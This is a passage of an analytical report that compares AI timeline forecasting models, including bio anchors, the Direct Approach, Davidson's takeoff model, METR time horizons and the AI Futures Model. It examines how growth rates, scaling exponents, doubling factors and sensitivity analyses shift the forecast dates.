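Alexander's retrospective gives somewhat different annual growth totals from the update, 3.6-fold assumed and 10.7-fold observed. It multiplies growth in spending, the falling price of computation, longer training runs and algorithmic progress. Both sources put assumed algorithmic progress at roughly 25% to 30% a year, so the gap between the update's assumed total of 2.5 and the retrospective's 3.6 comes from physical compute, which is assumed to grow about 2-fold a year in the update and 2.8-fold in the retrospective. The most likely reason is that the retrospective counts cheaper computation as a full factor, whereas the update took its figure from the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which hardware improves very slowly. The observed totals differ because the retrospective puts the growth of physical compute at 3.6-fold a year and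 the update puts it at four- to fivefold.

Over twelve orders of magnitude, these rates give the waits of about 22 and 12 years calculated earlier. Most of the ten-year difference comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. Correcting only that rate, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, shortens the wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth rate of physical compute shortens it to 18.

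*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that fixing this one parameter would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. The arithmetic only partly supports this. A 22-year wait from 2020 ends in about 2042, well before Cotra's median of about 2050, because growth slows in her model but stays constant in the formula. The retrospective also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers. In the update, those numbers alone gave late 2034, and the rest of the shift came from the judgement about present automation.

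### Growth rates from a forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) and 89 experts made predictions over four months. Rose Hadshar and the institute later used some of these predictions as inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, without changing its scaling law, judge or threshold.

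| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The growth inputs therefore moved the median by 16 years for the experts and 29 for the superforecasters. Spending growth had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. This order is a little surprising, because the superforecasters cut algorithmic progress by more than spending growth (about 0.29 orders of magnitude a year against 0.17, at the midpoints of the ranges). The order probably reflects the model's limits on both kinds of growth. Hadshar also gives a second, higher range for Epoch AI's algorithmic input,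 0.35 to 0.75, so the exact size of the change is unclear.

On algorithms, the tournament asked forecasters how much further the compute needed to match AlexNet would fall. Cotra had used the same measure and much the same data. A halving every 16 months is 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, which is the top of the experts' range. Most of the forecasters' range lay below the historical trend. Some forecasters pointed out that OpenAI's public leaderboard for the measure had received no new entries, and that researchers cared more about large models than about matching a result from 2012. These were good reasons to expect slow progress on the AlexNet measure, but not on frontier language models.

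### Are growth rates more important than scaling exponents?

Revisions to growth rates have generally moved forecast dates more than revisions to scaling exponents have. Raising annual growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold shortens the time needed to grow by twelve orders of magnitude by ten years, and the tournament's inputs moved the Direct Approach's dates 16 to 29 years later. The Chinchilla revision of Cotra's data exponent moves the date by one to two and a half years if the new line passes through the measurements. The largest shift from a corrected scaling law was ten years, in Epoch AI's notebook, and it depended on slow growth in the middle of the century.

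The growth rate affects the date less as the target gets closer. With only four orders of magnitude to go, growth of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year gives waits of 7.2 and 3.9 years. An exponent that raises the compute requirement by one order of magnitude still adds one to two years at any distance. Consistent with this, in the update of Davidson's model, which covers a shorter distance than Cotra's, the change in the requirement moves the date more than the change in growth does.

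The comparison also treats growth rates and scaling exponents as independent, although measured doubling times depend on fitted exponents. If the exponents in Ho's equation were 20% higher and the yearly improvement in loss stayed the same, algorithms would improve 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, and effective compute would take about a year longer to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Raising Cotra's data exponent by 20%, while keeping the line fitted to the measurements, adds about ten months if the growth rate is unchanged. An error in a scaling exponent can therefore change a timeline as much through the growth rate as through the compute requirement.

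In practice, a refit would change the yearly improvement as well as the exponent, and Ho and colleagues got similar doubling times from many versions of their equation, so the ratio varies less than either of its parts. Retraining old networks, as the OpenAI researchers did, requires no fitted exponent, but it compares two scaling curves at a single level of performance, so the result depends on that level if the curves have different slopes.

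The reconstruction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the most exposed to this problem. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over eleven years ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. This is equivalent to 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute would take 15 years with the lower rate and 12.4 years with the higher one. When the team fixed the coefficient instead, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, or 1.3-fold to 3.8-fold a year. The lower end of this range is the rate that Cotra chose by judgement in 2020, and the upper end is faster than the rate that replaced it.

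## 2025 to 2026: models anchored to task length and coding speed

The takeoff models took their compute requirement from biological anchors. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, released the AI Futures Model, which starts from the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. It extrapolates that length to the point where AI could replace an AI developer's programmers. The forecast depends on how much easier or harder each doubling of task length is than the one before, and changing that number alone can move the date by two decades. The forecast doesn't need an estimate of the brain's computation or a scaling law for training data.

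### From task length to a compute requirement

The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than all its human programmers. To forecast it, the group starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The model uses a stricter threshold of 80%. The forecasters judge how long a horizon an automated coder would need, count the doublings needed to get there from the present horizon, and convert them into growth in effective compute. They then use a simulation to estimate when developers will reach that level of effective compute. As in Davidson's model, AI contributes more and more to research, and the research has diminishing returns.

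If every doubling is equally hard, the conversion from effective compute to horizon is a power law. If the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon grows eightfold for each tenfold increase in effective compute. It is therefore proportional to effective compute to the power 0.9. Fifteen doublings require five orders of magnitude more effective compute, and would lengthen a horizon of 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, to about four working years. Kokotajlo at first assumed that an automated coder would require a horizon of three years.

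*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to tie the time horizon to compute instead of the calendar. In its simple model of research, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, so extrapolating the past trend by date would give forecasts that are too early once spending on compute slows. The model assumes that research depends on compute for experiments, and this assumption rules out a feedback loop in software alone.

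The required horizon is a guess. Kokotajlo has wondered whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The two are just over ten doublings apart, or about 41 months if each doubling takes four months. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers even three years far more than necessary.

### METR's measurements

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR collected 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list, and the longest take 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the average time of the successful ones set the length of most tasks. The team then ran 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

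probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), or about seven months. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

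The level of the trend line depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. On some of METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If an automated coder has to match the maintainers, the required task length rises by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling.

In January 2026, METR revised the measurements in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The new set has 228 tasks, and the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The table gives the doubling times, and its last column applies the revised pace to fifteen doublings.

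| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Fifteen doublings at the revised pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 8.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 5.4 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.6 years |

The first row hardly changed because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The trend in the second row became faster mainly because METR changed the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The starting year matters more than the tasks, and the data don't show which starting year is right for a forecast.

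A forum essay, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), puts the recent doubling time at three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. It predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base and could not keep doing so once it took a sizeable share of their compute. One reader pointed out that growth in the 80% horizon, which the AI Futures Model uses, already seemed to have slowed after o3.

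The older pace implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Early that year, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that month-old forecasts of AI's software engineering ability already felt much too conservative. METR may not be able to follow the trend much further with these tasks. It warned in May 2026, on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

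### Whether each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Project calls its parameter for successive doublings the "doubling difficulty growth factor". At 1, every doubling is as hard as the last. At 0.92, each needs 8% less than the one before, and above 1, each needs more. If the first doubling takes T0 months and the factor is d, then n doublings take

T = T0 × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

With T0 at four months, fifteen doublings take 60 months if d is 1, but only about 36 if d is 0.92.

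| Factor d | Fifteen doublings | Any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 86 months | No limit |
| 1.00 | 60 months | No limit |
| 0.95 | 43 months | At most 80 months |
| 0.92 | 36 months | At most 50 months |
| 0.90 | 32 months | At most 40 months |

When d is below 1, the shrinking intervals add up to a finite time, T0/(1 − d), after which the horizon becomes infinite. The intervals in the takeoff models also have a finite sum when the returns exponent is above 1.

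The full model applies the factor to the effective compute that each doubling needs, so the delay in years also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, the fifteen doublings require three orders of magnitude more effective compute with a factor of 0.92, instead of five with a factor of 1. At 0.92, the local scaling exponent linking the horizon to compute rises from 0.9 at the first doubling to 2.9 at the fifteenth, so no single exponent describes the relationship.

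Kokotajlo's main argument for a factor below 1 is that some AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach. A second argument is that a person who can do one-month tasks needs few new skills to do two-month tasks, but going from one-day to two-day tasks is harder. The first argument may not hold under METR's definition, which uses an AI's absolute success rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon.

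Past data barely constrain the factor. The horizon doubled about twelve times between GPT-2 and o3. If each doubling had taken 8% less time than the one before, and the average had been 207 days, the first would have taken about ten months and the last about four. That resembles the record, but so does a single switch in 2024 from one constant pace to a faster one. In the fifteen-doubling example, the total is 60 months if each doubling keeps taking four months, and 36 if the doublings keep getting shorter.

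Epoch AI compared eight such curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted each curve to early data, tested the predictions on later data, and repeated this with longer early periods. On METR's horizons and two other measures, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines on a logarithmic scale, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. The result favours a one-time change of pace, but on each measure several curves with continuing acceleration predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

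Human time may also be an uneven scale for difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor that changes difficulty by the same percentage at every doubling can't represent this. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty did rise nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time, but they see no reason for that pattern to continue beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. An automated coder may need a horizon of a year or more.

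### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

An earlier form of the parameter appeared in the timeline model for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. That model gave about 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the equation that this description implies. With H0 as the starting horizon and α as the share by which each doubling shortens, it is

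H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when t reaches T0/α. With the model's values of T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that happens after 45 months. Neither the starting horizon nor the required horizon affects this limit. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date for a "superhuman coder" was still 2026, although the median was 2035. (A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder.) The simulation drew most of its inputs from probability distributions but originally fixed α at 10%.

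titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 data points in METR's record. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another objection concerned the model's assumption about how much AI speeds up research. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of its authors had estimated the contribution of AI tools at 3% to 30%. The model applied this speed-up even to its "exponential" curve, so the horizon on that curve also grew faster than exponentially.

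Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. By then an updated version of the model already treated α as uncertain. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said that someone who accepted the rest of the model should give this more than a 10% chance, even if that person was certain that doublings don't get easier by themselves. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible. They also argued that a model cannot include every important factor if each one must be backed by data.

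titotal is right that the data could not justify 10%. The authors have a point too, because a forecaster who leaves the parameter out has set it to 1, and the data don't justify that either. The honest response is a wide distribution for α, which makes the forecast much less informative than the original graphs suggested.

### How far the date moves

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reports that changing the doubling factor in the December 2025 model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The other dates in the table come from Kokotajlo and from readers who changed inputs on the model's website.

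| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Doubling factor varied, by Kwa | 2028 to 2049 |
| Factor set to 1, by a reader | 2042 |
| Factor set to 0.99, by another reader | January 2040 |
| Present doubling time set to 9.5 months, same reader | December 2039 |
| Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's settings, factor set to 1 | 2034 |
| The same, with a present doubling time of about 4 months | 2030 |

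With Lifland's settings, the model's median was late 2030. Setting the factor to 1 moves Kokotajlo's date by only five years, partly because he required a shorter horizon, so the change had fewer doublings over which to accumulate. The last row shows that a shorter doubling time now can compensate for doubling times that don't shrink later. The two inputs are hard to estimate separately, because a forecaster who attributes the recent acceleration to a permanently faster pace has less reason to expect further acceleration.

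Changes to the model's structure have also moved the date by years. With median inputs and shrinking doubling times, the AI 2027 model predicted superhuman coders in January 2027, while the new model predicted them in December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to AI contributing less to research before full automation, partly because the old model neglected diminishing returns. Slower projected growth of compute and staff, the inclusion of compute for experiments, and revised inputs each added about a year.

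The AI Futures Project's next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They cited METR's revised tasks and newly measured models that had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

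The fifteen-doubling example suggests that the doubling time had a larger effect than the required horizon. With d at 0.92, shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves 13 months. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes the last 1.6 doublings, which take little more than a month each, so it saves about two months. If d were 1, the same cut would save six months.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

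The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa thought that the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the doubling factor, so he wrote a model with eight parameters that does without horizons. Its first equation is a version of the research equation in the takeoff models:

S' = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effort on each one by 1/(1−f), or by 100 at 99% automation. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

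The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into automation:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the automation velocity, which determines how fast the share rises after that. Moving from 50% to 99% takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute, so the result depends on the reciprocal of an exponent, as it did in the Direct Approach. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which gives an increase of between about 1,000-fold and 240 million-fold. Software efficiency in the model initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that pace, moving from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. In the model, automation shortens this time, while slower growth of compute after 2029 lengthens it.

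Kwa chose several assumptions to be conservative. In the model, AI never automates all research, plentiful work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce work on the rest, and there is no separate term for superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis varied one parameter at a time and drew the others from their ranges. High values of β and 1/v delayed 99% automation the most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Labour's share of research input mattered little because labour and compute both grow quickly in the model.

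Kwa concludes from these and similar trials that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of its range, delays 99% automation only to 2034. Slow automation pushes the date to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, meaning that effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. A later date would therefore need both parameters to be unfavourable. Kwa uses "stall" to mean that compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and developers run out of new ways to turn spending into performance.

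No single unfavourable parameter within Kwa's ranges delays the date much. This is weaker evidence about all reasonable models, because Kwa describes the ranges as "basically educated guesses" and wrote the model in about 15 hours. The model's fivefold annual gain in software efficiency is also above most published estimates of algorithmic progress. Testing the model on earlier years probably isn't possible, since AI did almost no AI research before 2025. Leaving out time horizons removed the doubling factor, but the forecaster still has to guess, through v, how effective compute translates into useful work.

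### Coding speed and revenue

In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the compute requirement for an automated coder, for much the same reasons that had led Kwa to drop time horizons. The group now gives most weight to coding speed-up, which is how many times faster a developer's programmers work with AI assistance.

A simple version needs only three numbers and assumes that the gain over working without AI, defined as the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months.

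With so few doublings, it matters much less whether they speed up. If each took 8% less time than the one before, the wait would shrink by less than three months, compared with 24 months in the fifteen-doubling example. The present value matters more, and estimates of it differ widely. The next table varies it and keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

| Present speed-up | Basis | Wait for a speed-up of 20 |
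|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of results from a METR experiment | 44 months |
| 1.2 | High end of the same results | 33 months |
| 1.7 | A private estimate for all AI research labour | 24 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

METR thinks its experimental figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Survey figures are probably too high, since an earlier METR experiment found that people overestimated how much AI had sped them up. The growth rate also relies on surveys. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because the second survey followed an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five months,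 deferring to colleagues.

The full model replaces the steady exponential with a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The forecaster enters the current speed-up and its doubling time, and from these the model calculates the effective compute at which AI could do all the coding.

The second new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extrapolated this relation and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used medians of five- to sevenfold a year. A hundredfold increase takes two years at tenfold growth, 2.4 years at sevenfold and 2.9 years at fivefold.

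The same revision added a simulation of the leading developer's training runs, since a better algorithm has little effect until someone trains an AI with it. This change lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast takeoffs are. It also lets the group estimate the effects of policies that slow AI development by limiting compute.

### Are the three anchors independent?

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue. He considered this agreement some reason for more confidence, because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also says that agreement among several independent trend lines should raise confidence.

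The three anchors are only partly independent. Their measurement errors are probably independent, since a badly designed METR task doesn't affect a staff survey or a company's accounts. But all three describe the same few companies during the same surge in reinforcement learning. If that surge was temporary, all three trends are too steep. Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, but none on a benchmark that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. All three versions of the AI Futures Model also use the same projections of compute and staff and the same equation for research progress.

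The three methods also share a source of error in the forecaster's judgement. Kokotajlo chose the required horizon, speed-up and revenue when he already had a view about the date. The group acknowledges that it may have favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the results of the simple speed-up model before he set his inputs for that anchor. He and Kokotajlo have the same evidence and the same three methods, but their forecasts for later milestones have not converged. Kokotajlo's own judgement therefore probably explains much of the agreement among his three dates.

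If each anchor's date has a typical error of two years, averaging three dates reduces the error to 1.2 years when the errors are independent, but only to 1.9 years when they have a correlation of 0.8. The new anchors make the forecast less dependent on the doubling factor than it was in December 2025, but they justify only a small increase in confidence about the year.

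## What the forecasters told their readers

Readers of the AI Futures Model could change the doubling factor on the model's website and see how strongly the forecast date depends on it. Some earlier forecasts made this harder. The forecasters all described their results as uncertain, and most named the fits they had used, but readers often couldn't tell which exponent mattered most or how far revising it would move the date.

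### Disclosure model by model

| Model | Input | Source | Single value or distribution | Can readers change it? | Published sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Data exponent, α | Named: a review of theory and experiments | Broad distribution | Yes, in a Python notebook | Three complete scenarios |
| Cotra | Algorithmic progress and compute prices | Named, but the algorithmic rate relies mainly on one study | Single trends | Yes, in a spreadsheet | Three complete scenarios |
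| Direct Approach | Loss exponents, α and β | Named: Hoffmann and colleagues | Distributions | Only by editing the code | None on the model's page |
| Direct Approach | Algorithmic progress | Named: a study of image classifiers, adjusted by an internal poll | Distribution | Yes, in the interactive version | None on the model's page |
| Davidson | Returns to software research, r | Named: a fit to an assumed rate of progress | Best guess, plus a distribution | Yes, on a website | Random sampling and a ranking of parameters |
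| AI Futures Model | Doubling factor | Judgement, informed by METR's data | Distribution | Yes, on a website | A basic analysis |
| Kwa | Difficulty exponent, β, and automation velocity, v | "Educated guesses" | Distributions | Yes, in a Python notebook | A plot for every parameter |

Cotra released a notebook for estimating the compute requirement and a template spreadsheet for estimating the date, with three completed copies: her best guess, a conservative forecast and an aggressive one. Another spreadsheet covers the horizon length, her largest uncertainty, and lets readers vary how training data are divided between short and long tasks. A share q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the average horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes. This lowers the compute requirement by 5.2 orders of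 magnitude, equivalent to about nine years of growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year.

She also gave a 10% probability to the compute requirement being higher than every anchor. She considered 25% defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra told early readers that her estimates were "very much in flux" because she had concentrated on the structure of the framework. She gave algorithmic progress much less attention, and admitted in the fourth part that she had done "very little research" into it. These warnings probably reached few of the people who used her median. Epoch AI notes in its summary that the report is over 200 pages long and had already informed work on AI governance, although few people were likely to have read it in full or to know its assumptions.

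Epoch AI told readers that its Direct Approach used the Chinchilla fit, and it published the distributions and the code. But users of the interactive model couldn't change the scaling law, so Convergence Analysis had to edit the notebook to find that the corrected fit shifted the timeline by ten years.

The printed description of the simulation also contradicts itself. The main text gives the growth in training spending as 146% to 246% a year, but the appendix gives it as 34% to 91%, a range that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. The appendix also keeps an older range for algorithmic progress, and its formula for gains from specialised chips takes the larger of two values where a cap requires the smaller. A reader who rebuilt the model from this description would probably not reproduce the published forecast.

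Below the model, Epoch AI lists its updates, including a fix for a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a few simulations. The page now gives a median of 2029, whereas Convergence Analysis recorded 2033 and the comparison with the forecasting tournament used 2036. The list doesn't include how far each update moved the date, so readers can't tell from it which changes account for the difference.

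Davidson's readers had more ways to see how the inputs affected the results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website with a "playground" for changing the inputs and four reports on the results. One report uses 10,000 random draws of the inputs, another repeats this with lower compute requirements, and a third compares scenarios. The fourth ranks the parameters by importance, using what Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

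The median date for full automation across the random draws is three years later than the date from Davidson's single best guesses. Based on the draws, there is a 10% chance of full automation by late 2029 and an 11% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100.

The AI Futures Project told readers that only some of its model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and it invited them to substitute their own. Five main sliders control the inputs with the largest effects, and checkboxes switch off parts of the model. One reader still found the number of parameters overwhelming and felt they had to trust whoever had estimated them. The developers made assumptions about how a company would divide its chips between experiments and other uses instead of calculating the best division. They expected this choice to affect the results less than other choices did, and said they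 would have liked more time to examine it.

### Varying the inputs one at a time or together

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the rest fixed. The result is easy to understand, but it depends on the values the forecaster chooses for the other inputs. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* tried two compute requirements in Davidson's playground, then doubled the returns to software research, r.

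| Compute requirement | Date with r = 1.25 | Date with r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2044 | 2033 |

Doubling r moves the forecast two years earlier with the lower requirement of 10^30 FLOP and 11 years earlier with the higher one. Someone who tested r only at 10^30 FLOP would conclude that it hardly matters. The combined effect of changing both inputs is also smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from 2044, doubling r moves the forecast 11 years earlier and lowering the requirement moves it 15 years earlier, but doing both moves it only 17 years earlier.

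With sampling, the forecaster doesn't have to choose a starting point. The forecaster gives every input a probability distribution, draws a value for each, runs the model and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting range of dates includes the effects of favorable and unfavorable combinations of inputs, but doesn't by itself show which inputs cause the spread. Kwa's plots for METR combine the two methods, varying one parameter while sampling the others, and show which parameters matter on average. Each plot follows one parameter and shows only the median, so readers can still miss a pair of inputs that matters mainly in combination.

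Most of these simulations draw at least some related inputs separately, even though an error in one often makes an error in another more likely. Suppose a forecast has twelve orders of magnitude to cover and growth of 3.6-fold, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, a year. The forecaster is 80% sure that each of these two numbers, the distance and the yearly growth in orders of magnitude, is within a factor of 1.5 of its central value. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median wait is 21.6 years in every row below.

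| Method | 80% range for the wait | Chance of less than 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Vary either input alone | 14.4 to 32.4 years | 3% |
| Sample both independently | 12.2 to 38.3 years | 9% |
| Sample both with a correlation of +0.5 | 14.4 to 32.4 years | 3% |
| Sample both with a correlation of −0.5 | 10.7 to 43.6 years | 14% |

If the correlation is positive, long distances tend to go with fast growth, so the errors partly cancel. This could happen in a forecast that combined the Direct Approach with Ho and colleagues' measure of algorithmic progress, because a lower scaling exponent would raise both the compute requirement and the estimated rate of progress. A negative correlation is also plausible, because if AI research is harder than expected, the target may need more compute and algorithms may improve more slowly.

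Cotra did include an important correlation by deriving the number of parameters, P, from the computation the model performs, F, so that the two rise and fall together. With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in F raises the compute requirement by one order of magnitude directly and by another 0.8 through the extra training data. If F and P each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, drawing them separately would give the requirement a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude from these two sources, while drawing them together gives 1.8. In the Direct Approach, by contrast, drawing exponents and coefficients separately makes the range too wide.

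Kwa drew most of his inputs independently, including AI's present share of research tasks and the speed at which that share rises, even though past progress links the two. His range for the share in January 2026 was 25% to 50%, and in a later discussion he supposed that it had been at most 20% a year earlier. If effective compute grew 13-fold in 2025, a rise from 20% to 50% requires a 1/v of 1.85 or less. Most of Kwa's range for 1/v, which runs from 1.5 to 4.2, is above that limit, so a simulation that starts at 50% and draws one of these higher values contradicts his own view of 2025.

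The AI Futures Project built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In 17% of all simulations, and 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, takeoff after full automation accelerated at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Kokotajlo was not sure that early dates really go with fast takeoff. He argued that if automation comes late, developers will have accumulated so much compute that takeoff could be extremely fast. The correlation is therefore another judgement that readers need to know about, and they could not see its effect by adjusting a slider for a single input.

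### Uncertainty about the form of the curve

All these methods keep the forecasting model's equations fixed. Epoch AI's simulation can draw thousands of values for the loss exponents, but it cannot produce the curve that Li and colleagues found, in which the data exponent changes with model size. The doubling factor in the AI Futures Model covers steady, accelerating and slowing trends, but not every possible shape. Kokotajlo has wondered whether to instead include a yearly chance that new methods will change the slope.

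The switch from the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model shows how much the choice of equations can affect a forecast. The developers had not realised that the older model left out diminishing returns to software research. It also contained an error in estimating how much AI contributes before full automation. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date. Part of the change came from revised inputs, but sampling within the old model would not have exposed the omission.

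A forecaster can test for such problems by building a second model with different equations. Kwa did this for the AI Futures Model and published a list of the differences, with his reasons. He noted that one of his simplifications, which lets compute and labour replace each other more easily, shortens the timeline. Epoch AI warned that models like the Direct Approach, which extrapolate trends without explaining what drives them, can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

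### Would a formal analysis have exposed Cotra's error?

Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn, now of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that her model was probably overconfident. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes his objection that the model used fixed central values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic requirements instead of distributions that change over time. The example above supports him, because fixing the growth rate reduces the chance of a wait under 12 years from 9% to 3%.

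Hobbhahn's version of the model assumed faster algorithmic progress and lower compute requirements, which moved the median from about 2052 to 2036. His version still used fixed halving times, so he widened his personal forecast by hand.

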